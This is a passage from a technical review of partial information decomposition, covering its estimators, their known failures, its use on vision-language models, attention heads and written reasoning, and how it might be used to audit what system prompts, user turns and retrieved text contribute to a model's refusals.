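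Their main test contained two hidden mechanisms. Sources 1 and 2 shared a large noise term with opposite signs, so adding them cancelled the noise and revealed one part of the target. Sources 3, 4 and 5 revealed the other part in the same way, but only when all three were added. The method gave 5.4 bits of second-order synergy and 4.7 bits of third-order synergy, as the design would suggest. It also gave 0.5 bits for the fourth order and −1.3 for the fifth, although no mechanism involved four or five sources. To find the groups responsible, Lyu and colleagues applied the method to every pair and every triplet separately, and the correct pair and triplet stood out clearly. Estimates from 1,000 samples were very close to the exact values.

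Computing every order took too long with 15 sources because the number of groups grows quickly. Computing only total synergy and unique information took less than a second, even with 300 sources.

BROJA's union information also extends to many Gaussian variables. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) minimises the joint information while preserving the relationship between each source and each component of the target. The $\mathcal M$-information is the amount by which the actual joint information exceeds this minimum. It is a single number for everything that pairs of variables cannot explain, and it doesn't show which sources are involved. The algorithm also treats every coordinate as a separate source, so on embeddings it would count interactions between two coordinates of the same system prompt's embedding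 along with interactions between the system prompt and the user turn.

### Learning the joint distribution with BATCH

Liang and colleagues' BATCH does not require the Gaussian assumption. It estimates the four BROJA atoms from a set of conversations labelled by class. The two sources can be of any type, but the target must consist of classes, such as refusal and answer.

BATCH processes a few hundred conversations at a time. For each class, it builds a square table with a row for each conversation's system prompt and a column for each conversation's user turn. Neural networks give every combination a positive score. The Sinkhorn step then turns these scores into probabilities that agree with both source–target pairs. It rescales the rows until their sums match the probabilities for the system prompts, then rescales the columns to match those for the user turns. Rescaling the columns slightly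 changes the row sums, so the algorithm alternates between the two until both sets of sums match. Training then adjusts the networks to minimize the joint information.

Classifiers trained on each source alone supply the probabilities that the sums must match, so their errors carry over into the atoms. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the union information is too high. By the BROJA equations, this makes unique information too high and both redundancy and synergy too low. A small batch also contains few of the possible combinations. BATCH cannot use a continuous target such as log-odds unless the auditor first divides it into ranges.

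### Reshaping data into Gaussian form with Flow-PID

Zhao and colleagues' Flow-PID instead transforms the data so that Gaussian formulas apply. It uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks whose transformations can be reversed exactly, with a separate network for each source and for the target. Reversible transformations lose no information, and Zhao and colleagues prove that these leave all the BROJA atoms unchanged.

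Training tries to make each source–target pair Gaussian. For source $i$, it maximises the average of

$$\log \mathcal N\big(f_i(x_i),f_Y(y)\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}\right|+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_Y}{\partial y}\right|,$$

where $f_i$ and $f_Y$ are the networks and $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density that best fits the transformed pair. The last two terms measure how much the networks stretch the data. Without them, the networks could score well by squeezing all the data into a tiny region. Thin-PID then computes the atoms from the covariances of the transformed data.

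Such networks cannot make every pair Gaussian. When each variable is a single number, a continuous reversible transformation can stretch or reverse its scale, but it leaves the pattern of dependence between ranks intact. If the log-odds of a refusal are high for both very short and very long requests, they will still be high at both ends after any such transformation, which is impossible for a Gaussian pair. The method fails on the XOR example for a different reason. Both source–target pairs can already be Gaussian and independent, so training has nothing to correct, and the synergy still does not appear in the covariances.

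#### Tests with known atoms

Zhao and colleagues first drew samples from Gaussian systems, whose atoms they could compute exactly. They then cubed the values of one source and took cube roots of the other source and the target. These changes are reversible, so the true atoms stay the same. They compared Flow-PID with Tilde-PID, which they applied directly to the distorted values. The target had two dimensions throughout:

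| Dimensions of the sources | Atoms | Redundant | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | True | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.01 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 2.14 |
| | Tilde-PID | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.25 |
| 30 and 10 | True | 2.92 | 2.18 | 0 | 0.25 | 5.35 |
| | Flow-PID | 2.18 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.17 | 3.48 |
| | Tilde-PID | 1.09 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 2.16 |
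| 256 and 256 | True | 7.85 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 8.94 |
| | Flow-PID | 3.79 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.36 | 4.30 |
| | Tilde-PID | 1.94 | 0 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 4.35 |

Flow-PID ranked the atoms correctly in these three systems and in two others, but it recovered only about half to three-quarters of the total information. Tilde-PID assigned most of the unique information to the wrong source, even with a million samples. Cubing source 1 probably weakened its linear relationship with the target. The paper also lists results for 512 dimensions, but Tilde-PID's values there are identical to those for 30 and 10, which suggests a copying error. The test favours Flow-PID, because a transformation that makes the data perfectly Gaussian is certain to exist.

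The second test used yes/no labels, which no reversible transformation can make Gaussian. Each source contained 50 hidden numbers of its own and 50 that it shared with the other source. Zhao and colleagues made the label depend on different sets of these numbers and compared Flow-PID with BATCH:

| Label designed to be | Atoms | Redundant | Unique to source 1 | Unique to source 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
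| Redundant | Reference | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Unique and synergistic | Reference | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| | BATCH | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.06 |
| | Flow-PID | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.12 |

Both methods also identified purely unique information correctly. BATCH recovered 0.30 bits out of 0.56 for source 1, and Flow-PID recovered 0.49.

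Zhao and colleagues obtained the reference values by converting the accuracy of the best prediction model into an amount of information and dividing it among the atoms according to the intended design, rather than by computing the atoms. For the synergistic label, BROJA would probably divide the information differently. Suppose a label records whether the sum of two independent Gaussian numbers is positive, with one number in each source. Each number alone gives 0.28 bits about the label, and the two together give 1 bit. The sources play identical roles, so BROJA assigns 0.28 bits to redundancy and 0.72 to synergy. Flow-PID's estimates of 0.12 for redundancy and 0.30 for synergy are in almost exactly this proportion. The labels in the test followed a more complicated rule, but some of the redundancy that Zhao and colleagues count as overestimation may be correct under BROJA, the measure that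 both methods estimate.

#### Impossible totals on real data

Flow-PID usually gave much higher information estimates than BATCH on real datasets. Zhao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since models reach over 75% accuracy on many datasets where BATCH's total estimate is below 0.5. But 75% accuracy on a balanced yes/no question requires only 0.19 bits.

Some of Flow-PID's totals exceed the 1 bit that a yes/no label can hold. On VQA 2.0, its atoms add up to 1.24 bits. On MUStARD, a set of 690 video clips labelled as sarcastic or not, the atoms for audio and text add up to 1.88 bits. This is probably because Flow-PID treats the label as a continuous variable, which has no such limit. An auditor whose target is whether the model refused would face the same problem.

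### Estimators that use ranks and distances

In *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) estimate BROJA for two sources and a target that are each a single number. They first replace each value with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and use functions called copulas to describe how the ranks depend on one another. They fit one copula to each source–target pair and keep both fixed, as BROJA requires. Only the copula linking the two sources at a given target value can vary. A small neural network sets that copula's correlation for each target value to minimise the conditional mutual information.

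The result is an upper bound on the unique information of one source. The other atoms follow from the three equations once the user has estimated the mutual informations. For Gaussian variables with positive correlations $\rho_1>\rho_2$ to the target, the exact answer is

$$U_1=\frac12\log_2\frac{1-\rho_2^2}{1-\rho_1^2}.$$

Correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.415 bits of unique information. The method agreed closely with this formula, but Pakman and colleagues tested it with Gaussian copulas, so the correct solution was among the candidates. With other data, all of the candidate copulas may have the wrong shape. If the bound is too high, the method overestimates unique information and underestimates redundancy and synergy by the same amount. Pakman and colleagues say the method could be extended to more dimensions, but for now an auditor would have to reduce each prompt to one number.

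For shared exclusions, Ehrlich and colleagues developed an estimator that extends Kraskov and colleagues' method for ordinary mutual information, which estimates the density of the data around each sample from the distance to its nearest neighbours. Shared exclusions concerns what an observer learns from "$X_1=x_1$ or $X_2=x_2$", so a sample can count as a neighbour if it is close in either source. The estimator works on samples of continuous variables without assuming the shape of their distribution, and it can handle more than two sources. Ehrlich and colleagues demonstrated it on data from a simulated energy management system.

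The main difficulty with Ehrlich and colleagues' measure is that the redundancy depends on the sources' units. For continuous variables, they define the density of the "or" statement as the sum of the two sources' densities, $f(x_1)+f(x_2)$. Recording the first source in millimetres instead of metres divides its density by 1,000, so the sum consists almost entirely of the second source's density. The redundancy then approaches the second source's full mutual information with the target. If the first and second sources have correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with the target, changing the units could move the redundancy from close to 0.32 bits to close to 0.74 bits. With a redundancy of 0.74 bits, the second source's unique information would be about −0.42 bits.

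Ehrlich and colleagues recommend putting comparable variables on the same scale, or converting them to ranks if their precision varies with their density. Embeddings of a short user turn and a long retrieved document have no obvious common scale, especially if they come from different models. Distances are also less informative in high dimensions, where a sample's nearest neighbours may be hardly closer than the other samples.

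### Comparison of the estimators

| Estimator | Measure | Sources | Target | Main assumptions | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde-PID | BROJA | 2 | Continuous, any dimension | Jointly Gaussian data | Misses nonlinear relationships; bias correction is poor when both sources are mainly unique |
| Thin-PID | BROJA | 2 | Continuous, any dimension | Jointly Gaussian data | Misses nonlinear relationships; has no bias correction |
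| Closed-form Gaussian | Conditional independence | 2 or more | Continuous, any dimension | Jointly Gaussian data | Negative synergy; no redundancy for three or more sources |
| $\mathcal M$-information | Extension of BROJA's union information | 2 or more | Continuous, any dimension | Jointly Gaussian data | Gives only a total; treats every coordinate as a source |
| BATCH | BROJA | 2 | Classes | Accurate classifiers and complete training | Recovered about half of the information in tests |
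| Flow-PID | BROJA | 2 | Continuous; also tried on classes | A reversible transformation can make the data Gaussian | Totals above 1 bit for yes/no labels; low totals in high dimensions |
| Copula estimator | BROJA | 2 | A single number | Copulas of the right shape | Tested only with one-dimensional variables; overestimates unique information if the bound is loose |
| Nearest neighbours | Shared exclusions | 2 or more | Continuous | Sources on comparable scales | Results change with the units |

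None of these estimators is well suited to a yes/no refusal with three long texts as sources. BATCH can use the refusal directly as its target, but it handles only two sources. The closed-form method can handle all three texts, but it needs a continuous target and linear relationships.

### Checking an estimate when the answer is unknown

Nobody knows the true atoms of a real set of conversations, and different estimators can give different answers. On MUStARD, Liang and colleagues' earlier methods estimated synergy to be the largest atom for every pair drawn from video, audio and text. Flow-PID estimated redundancy to be largest for video and audio, and information unique to the text to be largest for both pairs that included text. All these methods estimate BROJA, so the choice of measure cannot explain the difference. The disagreement also weakens the advice to ignore the exact values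 and look only at which atom is largest.

The usefulness of estimated atoms is also weak evidence that they are correct. Zhao and colleagues used the atoms of a new dataset to find the most similar synthetic dataset, then recommended the models that had done best on it. The recommended models reached at least 96.7% of the best available accuracy with Flow-PID and at least 95.2% with BATCH. Both methods led to good choices even where their atoms contradicted each other.

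Some errors in the estimated total are easy to detect. The total cannot exceed the entropy of a yes/no target, or be lower than the minimum implied by a classifier's accuracy on new data. For example, if half of the conversations are refusals and a classifier predicts refusals with 90% accuracy, the inputs must give at least 0.53 bits of information about refusal. These limits cannot be used to detect errors in how an estimator divides the total.

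A more demanding check is to plant a known answer in the auditor's own data. She keeps the real embeddings but replaces the outcomes with ones that follow a rule, such as refusing when the prompt and the request name different departments. She can then calculate the correct atoms from the departments alone and see whether the estimator estimates them correctly from the embeddings. The rules should include XOR, which Gaussian methods can miss completely, and AND, for which the correct atoms depend on the measure. The test sample should be the same size as the real one, since a method that works with a million examples may fail with a thousand. Success would show that the estimator can detect these patterns in these texts, but the model's real behaviour may follow a pattern she did not test.

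Planted outcomes cannot reveal problems with how the conversations were collected. All of these estimators assume that the sample is representative, but a log may be missing some inputs for reasons related to the outcome. For example, if a system saves retrieved documents only when the model answers, the complete records contain no refusals, so every atom is zero. Less extreme gaps distort the atoms less obviously, as in the chest X-ray study by Choi and colleagues. An auditor therefore needs to know why inputs are missing before deciding how to reweight the remaining conversations.

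## What the decomposition has found inside neural networks

*The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (2017), by Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, was an early application of PID to neural networks. Generative networks learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, cites the 2017 paper as evidence that representations shift from redundancy towards synergy during training. Later researchers used PID to study fairness, image generators and misleading correlations in datasets, according to Halder and colleagues. Better estimators have since made it possible to apply PID to large pretrained models, and several recent studies also alter the model or its inputs to test what the atoms mean.

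### Images and text in vision-language models

A vision-language model has two natural sources, the image and the text, much like a system prompt and a user turn. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured what each contributes to the answers of 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench covers general visual reasoning, POPE and Reefknot test whether a model invents objects or relationships, and PMC-VQA covers medicine.

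Each model answered every question three times, once with both inputs, once with only the image and once with only the text. To remove an input, Xiu and colleagues replaced all of its embeddings with random noise of the same mean and spread. The target was the model's own probability for each answer option, so the atoms describe its answers whether they are right or wrong. BATCH, the neural-network estimator of BROJA, then calculated the atoms from these probabilities and the average embedding of each input. The researchers trained BATCH's networks on three quarters of the questions, which left between 500 and 1,083 per dataset for the estimates.

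Most of the information was either synergistic or unique to the text, and usually little was redundant or unique to the image. Synergy made up a larger share on MMBench and POPE, while text-unique information dominated on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where the models' accuracy was typically 20–30% lower. Xiu and colleagues conclude that MMBench and POPE depend more on combining image and text, and the other two datasets on knowledge stored in the language part of the model.

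They then ranked the 26 models by each quantity and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other:

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Redundancy minus synergy and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
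| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | −0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.40 |

Models with more synergy were clearly more accurate on the first two datasets. The relationship was weaker on the others, and on Reefknot it could be due to chance ($p=0.07$). But interaction information, the older quantity $R-S$, correlates with accuracy about as well as synergy does, and better on PMC-VQA. These correlations therefore give little reason to prefer PID to this simpler measure.

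The last column comes from an intervention in which Xiu and colleagues removed the images and recorded how much accuracy each model lost. Models with more synergy lost more, which they take as confirmation that synergy captures reliance on the image. However, the synergy estimate already uses the answers that a model gives when noise replaces the image, so the two quantities are related by construction. An accurate model also has more accuracy to lose. And removing the image destroys both image-unique information and synergy, so the test cannot separate their effects.

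The required answer format may also inflate the correlations. An answer counted as correct only if its first token was the right letter, and older models such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu often reply in sentences. If a model gave the listed options too little total probability, Xiu and colleagues replaced its answer with equal probabilities for every option, which removes any information. A model that doesn't follow the required format could score low on both accuracy and synergy even if it combines images and text well.

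Some of the values are also hard to interpret. For a Reefknot question with four options, the paper lists 0.57 bits unique to the image and 1.87 bits unique to the text for Gemma 3 4B, with no redundancy or synergy. These total 2.44 bits, but four options have at most 2 bits of entropy. An average over a dataset cannot exceed that limit, although a value for a single question can. If these are averages, one possible cause is that the three sets of answers come from separate runs with different noise, so they may not fit the single joint distribution that the PID equations assume.

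To check two of their own choices, Xiu and colleagues tried three ways of condensing the embeddings and three confidence thresholds on four models, and the main atoms hardly changed. Several estimates were the same to three decimal places for all three ways of condensing the embeddings. This suggests that the estimates are stable, but also that the embeddings have little influence on them.

Model families differed in consistent ways. The InternVL and Qwen families had relatively high synergy on both kinds of task, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more text-unique information. In one example, four models were asked which US state a map shows. All four correctly chose Massachusetts, and the Qwen and Llama models did so with high synergy. Gemma 3 favoured Vermont when it had only the text, and adding the image corrected its answer without any synergy.

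Model size had a less consistent effect. In ten comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, synergy's share of the information and accuracy each rose nine times, but the exceptions were different comparisons. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points between the two larger Qwen2-VL models, while synergy's share barely changed. Between the two smaller Qwen2.5-VL models, accuracy rose by 1.3 points while synergy's share fell by 6.3 points.

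Xiu and colleagues also estimated the atoms at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate states to get an answer from each layer. Text-unique information generally increased until the second-to-last layer, then dropped at the last layer as synergy rose sharply. Two of the six models gave no meaningful intermediate answers, and one of the other four did not show the drop. The rise in synergy may partly reflect the method, because training fits the output layer only to the final state.

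Finally, they retrained LLaVA-1.5 and estimated the atoms at eight points during training. The atoms all stayed near zero while the model learned to align image embeddings with its language part. Synergy and text-unique information rose only when it began learning to follow instructions about images. Most of the increase was synergy in the 7-billion-parameter version and text-unique information in the 13-billion version.

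The study reports three limits. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it does not cover free text. The atoms describe behaviour when noise replaces an input, which may differ from behaviour when the input is naturally absent. The results are correlations, so they do not establish how a model reaches its answers.

### Attention heads over time

PID can also be applied to a model's internal parts, such as its attention heads. Each layer contains many heads, and each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the model's internal state. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave several models 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to writing stories, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token they recorded the norm (length) of each head's output vector, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each response.

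They analysed these series in pairs. The sources are the two heads' values at one token, and the target is the same two heads' values at the next token:

$$I(X^1_t,X^2_t;\,X^1_{t+1},X^2_{t+1}).$$

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID), developed by Mediano and colleagues, extends PID to such cases. At each of two consecutive tokens, information can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head, or synergistic, which gives $4\times4=16$ atoms. For example, one atom is information that is unique to the first head at the first token and redundant between both heads at the second. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used only two of the 16 atoms, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. For each head, they averaged each of these atoms over all the pairs that include that head. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted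 one rank from the other.

The most synergistic attention heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. This pattern held for Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and for DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units analysed were experts, subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the pattern with the human brain, where earlier work found more synergy in association areas than in sensory and motor areas.

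A second group, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), found the same pattern with fewer prompts. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, they used ten school maths problems and five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They also compared the models' internal states for word sequences with the same abstract structure, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The states were most alike in the middle layers, which is evidence, independent of PID, of abstract processing there.

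#### What happens when researchers disturb the heads

Both groups supported their rankings by intervening on the heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that switching off heads in order of synergy changed next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic heads and least when they added it to the most redundant ones. Zhang and colleagues obtained the same order by progressively removing heads from Gemma 3 12B.

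Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so removing them largely amounts to damaging the middle of the network, while random heads come from every depth. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping whole middle layers also disturbed later computation more than skipping other layers, so a head's position, rather than its synergy, might explain its importance. Comparing high-synergy and low-synergy heads within the same layer would be a fairer test, but neither paper describes one.

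Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its heads. They chose the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, and ran each version five times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. The standard deviations measure variation between runs, so these figures do not show how many more problems the model solved. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce written solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. The group suggests that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any head can support, while reinforcement learning depends on generalisation.

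#### What norms and pairs leave out

The norm measures the size of a head's output but not its content. A head that pushes the model towards refusing in one conversation and equally hard towards answering in another gets the same value in both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification, and they leave out the multilayer perceptrons, which contain a large share of a model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that analysing pairs can miss interactions among larger groups, as in the earlier example with an odd number of markers.

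These atoms describe how well two heads' activity predicts the target, which is the same heads' activity one token later. They do not measure what any head contributes to the model's answer, so synergy here means something different from synergy between an image and a question.

The formulas of Zhang and colleagues have a further problem when two heads are completely independent. Suppose each head's current value gives 1 bit of information about its own next value and none about the other's. Together they give 2 bits about their joint future, and we would expect both bits to be unique information that stays unique. But the group uses minimum mutual information, which sets each redundancy to the smallest of the relevant mutual informations. The solution then has 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, while the other atoms, some of them negative, add up to zero.

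Minimum mutual information fails on the two-bit copy in the same way. A head with a high synergy rank may therefore work independently of the other heads. Removing it could still do unusual damage, because no other head duplicates it, but that damage would not be evidence of integration. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define redundancy with $I_{\min}$, which treats the two-bit copy the same way, so the problem may affect their ranking too.

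#### Redundant triples in the first layer

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) looked at groups of three heads. For 500 school maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head attended to most, estimated the entropies of single heads, pairs and triples, and calculated the interaction information of each triple. This measure has no separate target, so it is not PID. Every triple had negative interaction information, which means redundancy under the paper's sign convention. For GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, the triples came from the first layer.

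This seems to agree with the finding that early layers are redundant, but the numbers have a simpler explanation. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT has a mutual information of 6.215 nats (nats are like bits, but use natural logarithms). That is exactly $\ln 500$. If a head's record is different for each of the 500 problems, its estimated entropy is $\ln 500$, the highest possible value for that sample. Any pair or triple that includes it has the same entropy. The mutual information of two such heads is then

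$$\ln 500+\ln 500-\ln 500=\ln 500,$$

and the interaction information of three is $-\ln 500$. Three heads with nothing in common would give the same result.

The example from GPT-2 fits this explanation. Its first three heads have an interaction information of −5.403, and one of them has a lower entropy than the others. If the joint entropy of every pair and triple is at the ceiling, the formula returns minus the entropy of the lower-entropy head. Any pair that includes this head should then have a mutual information of 5.4, and the lowest pair values in the paper are about 5.4. The redundancy is therefore probably an effect of the small sample.

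Bouchaffra also used the method to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The scores use only single heads and pairs, so this experiment does not test the finding about triples.

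### Repeated steps in written reasoning

Halder and colleagues apply PID to the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. Their method, SLIDER, treats the current step as one source, all the previous steps together as the other, and the final answer as the target. If the current step only repeats earlier work, its information about the answer should be redundant. The repetition index of step $i$ is

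$$\text{RRI}_i=R-\eta\max\{U_i,\,S\},$$

where $U_i$ is the information unique to the current step and $\eta\ge 1$ sets how strict the test is. A positive value marks the step as repetitive.

A single solution gives one sample. To get more, Halder and colleagues have another language model rewrite the problem and its solution with different numbers, keeping the steps in the same order. They generate up to 50 versions of each problem, sort the embeddings of the steps and answers into ten clusters, and estimate the BROJA atoms with CVX. Ten clusters for each of three variables give a table of 1,000 cells. Lorenz and colleagues' rule of thumb is to have more than four samples per cell, which would require over 4,000 versions.

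On PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators have marked redundant steps, the index classified 61.9% of the steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for a method that compares the similarity of embeddings and 48.4% for one that measures how much information a step adds. Both baselines did about as well as a coin flip, and the index still misclassified more than a third of the steps.

One difficulty is that mutual information ignores the work needed to get from one number to another. One of the test problems says that James runs $x$ miles a day for five days a week at 10 miles an hour, and asks how many hours he runs. Only $x$ varies between versions. Once a solution has calculated $5x$, an observer can work out the answer, $x/2$. With exact numbers, all the information in the division step would therefore be redundant, even though the division is necessary. Halder and colleagues nevertheless estimate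 0.71 bits of unique information for the step that states the answer, which must come from the way the embeddings and clusters represent the text.

The number of clusters can also change whether a step counts as repetitive. For the fifth step of the same solution, redundancy was the largest atom with 10, 15 and 20 clusters, which Halder and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But at $\eta=1.25$, their strictness setting for this problem, the index is 0.15 with 10 clusters, 0.13 with 15 and −0.01 with 20, so the step no longer counts as repetitive with 20 clusters.

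To score a whole solution, they count its repetitive steps. This count had a strong rank correlation with the length of the solution:

| Model | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Longer solutions tend to have more steps to count, so some of this correlation is built in, although the method divides very long solutions into at most ten steps. The figures also compare averages of groups of solutions with similar lengths, which hides the variation between individual solutions and usually makes a correlation stronger.

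Halder and colleagues ran two experiments that went beyond correlation. In the first, they inserted random errors into a step of simple arithmetic solutions. The step's unique information fell, as they had proved it should for independent noise. In the second, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of solutions with different average repetition scores. Training on less repetitive solutions made the model write shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Since the score rises with length, choosing the shorter solution for each problem might work equally well.

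Neither experiment shows which steps the original model relied on. The atoms describe how well the text of a step predicts the text of the answer. To find out whether the model used a step, researchers would have to remove or change that step and let the model continue.

### Hallucination and "synergy heads"

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something that is not in the image. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to attention heads that it calls synergy heads. The paper cites PID as its inspiration but does not estimate mutual information or any of its atoms.

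Instead, Qin and colleagues record a head's output with both inputs, with only the image, with only the text, and with noise in place of both. They measure how similar these outputs are by the angle between them. The image score is how much closer the output is to the normal one with only the image than with noise, and the text score is defined in the same way. The synergy score is the total effect minus the image and text scores. They state that this is not true synergy. Even if each score matched the corresponding mutual information exactly, the remainder would be $S-R$, which is interaction information with the sign reversed.

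The classification of heads makes little use of the synergy score. It labels heads that lean strongly towards the image or the text as visual or language heads, and the other active heads as synergy heads. A synergy head therefore responds to both inputs fairly evenly, whether or not it combines them.

In these heads, the average ratio of image to text scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.54 when the model produced correct words and from 0.28 to 0.62 when it hallucinated. To test whether this drift causes hallucination, Qin and colleagues rescaled the image and text components to give the image a fixed share. With a share of 0.5, the proportion of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an object that was not in the image fell from 51.0% to 36.9%.

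It supports their explanation less well than it first appears, because most of the improvement did not require a balanced ratio. With an image share of only 0.3, close to the level they associate with hallucination, the proportion was only 39.0%. On a broader test of answer quality, a share of 0.3 did lower the score slightly, from 72.5 to 72.1, while 0.6 raised it to 75.2. An earlier method that strengthens attention to the image without dividing up the information reached 36.4% on the caption test, although it did worse on several others.

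### Which findings depend on the measure

| Study | Sources and target | Measure and estimator | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text; the model's answer | BROJA, with BATCH | Removing the image |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norms of two heads; the same norms one token later | ΦID with $I_{\min}$, using the software of Mediano and colleagues | Switching off heads, adding noise, fine-tuning selected heads |
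| Zhang and colleagues | Norms of two heads; the same norms one token later | ΦID with minimum mutual information | Removing heads and layers |
| Bouchaffra | Three heads; no separate target | Interaction information, from counts | Removing heads, with scores that ignore triples |
| Halder and colleagues | Current and previous steps; the final answer | BROJA, with CVX on clusters | Inserting errors, fine-tuning on selected solutions |
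| Qin and colleagues | Image and text; a head's output | Similarity scores, not PID | Rescaling the image and text components |

None of the four studies that use PID or ΦID reports comparing its results with those from a second measure. For two sources and one target, switching to another non-negative measure can raise the redundancy by at most the smaller of the two original unique atoms, and lower it by at most the smaller of the original redundancy and synergy.

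In most of the results on images and text, redundancy and image-unique information were small, so another non-negative measure would give similar amounts of synergy. POPE is an exception because redundancy was larger there.

The repetition index is more sensitive to the choice of redundancy measure. For the fifth step in the problem about James, with ten clusters, redundancy could be from 0.48 to 0.75 bits. The index would then range from −0.19 to 0.41, so whether the step counts as repetitive depends on the measure.

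The attention-head rankings are the findings most likely to change with the choice of redundancy measure. Minimum mutual information gives two independent heads 2 bits of persistent synergy, while a measure that treated their information as unique would give them none. It is not known whether the middle layers would still stand out under such a measure.

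## Applying the decomposition to system prompts, user turns and retrieved text

To apply PID, an auditor needs a set of prompts whose parts vary, and the atoms then describe the model's behaviour on that set. PID cannot divide a single response among the parts of its prompt, because each part has only one value and its mutual information with the response is therefore zero, even if the model samples its replies at random.

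### Choosing the prompts

The amount of information attributed to the system prompt can depend on which system prompts the auditor includes. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested five models on 36 biology prompts under four system prompts. One was empty, one gave the model the role of a senior researcher, one described the user as an accredited researcher, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt. Amazon Nova Pro never refused under the first three and refused 86.7% of the time under the last. If the four are equally common, the system prompt gives 0.61 bits of information about whether Nova Pro refuses. If the auditor leaves out the restrictive one, it gives 0 bits. Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least 94% of the time under all four, so for that model the system prompt gives only 0.02 bits.

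The requests matter as much as the system prompts. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether models leak personal data from a file in their context. The models leaked data in 83.3% of baseline conversations when the scenarios were designed to be adversarial, and in 12% when they were ordinary.

A set of inputs can also contain a regularity that real traffic lacks. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studied email agents that decide whether to follow a link or block it as phishing. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails, the link went to the sender's own domain. System prompts that made the agent check for a match therefore worked very well on this benchmark, but they blocked far more legitimate emails when the links led to other domains. Atoms calculated from the benchmark would have the same limitation.

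An auditor can take prompts from a log of real conversations or design them herself. Logged prompts reflect real use, but their parts are correlated. For example, a hospital's system prompt appears with medical questions, so it may predict refusals only because of what the hospital's users ask. Designed prompts avoid this problem because the auditor decides which parts occur together.

### A factorial design

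The standard way to do this is a factorial design, an experiment that combines every variant of one factor with every variant of the others. For a language model, the steps would be:

1. Write several variants of the system prompt, the user turn and the retrieved text, and decide how common each variant should be.
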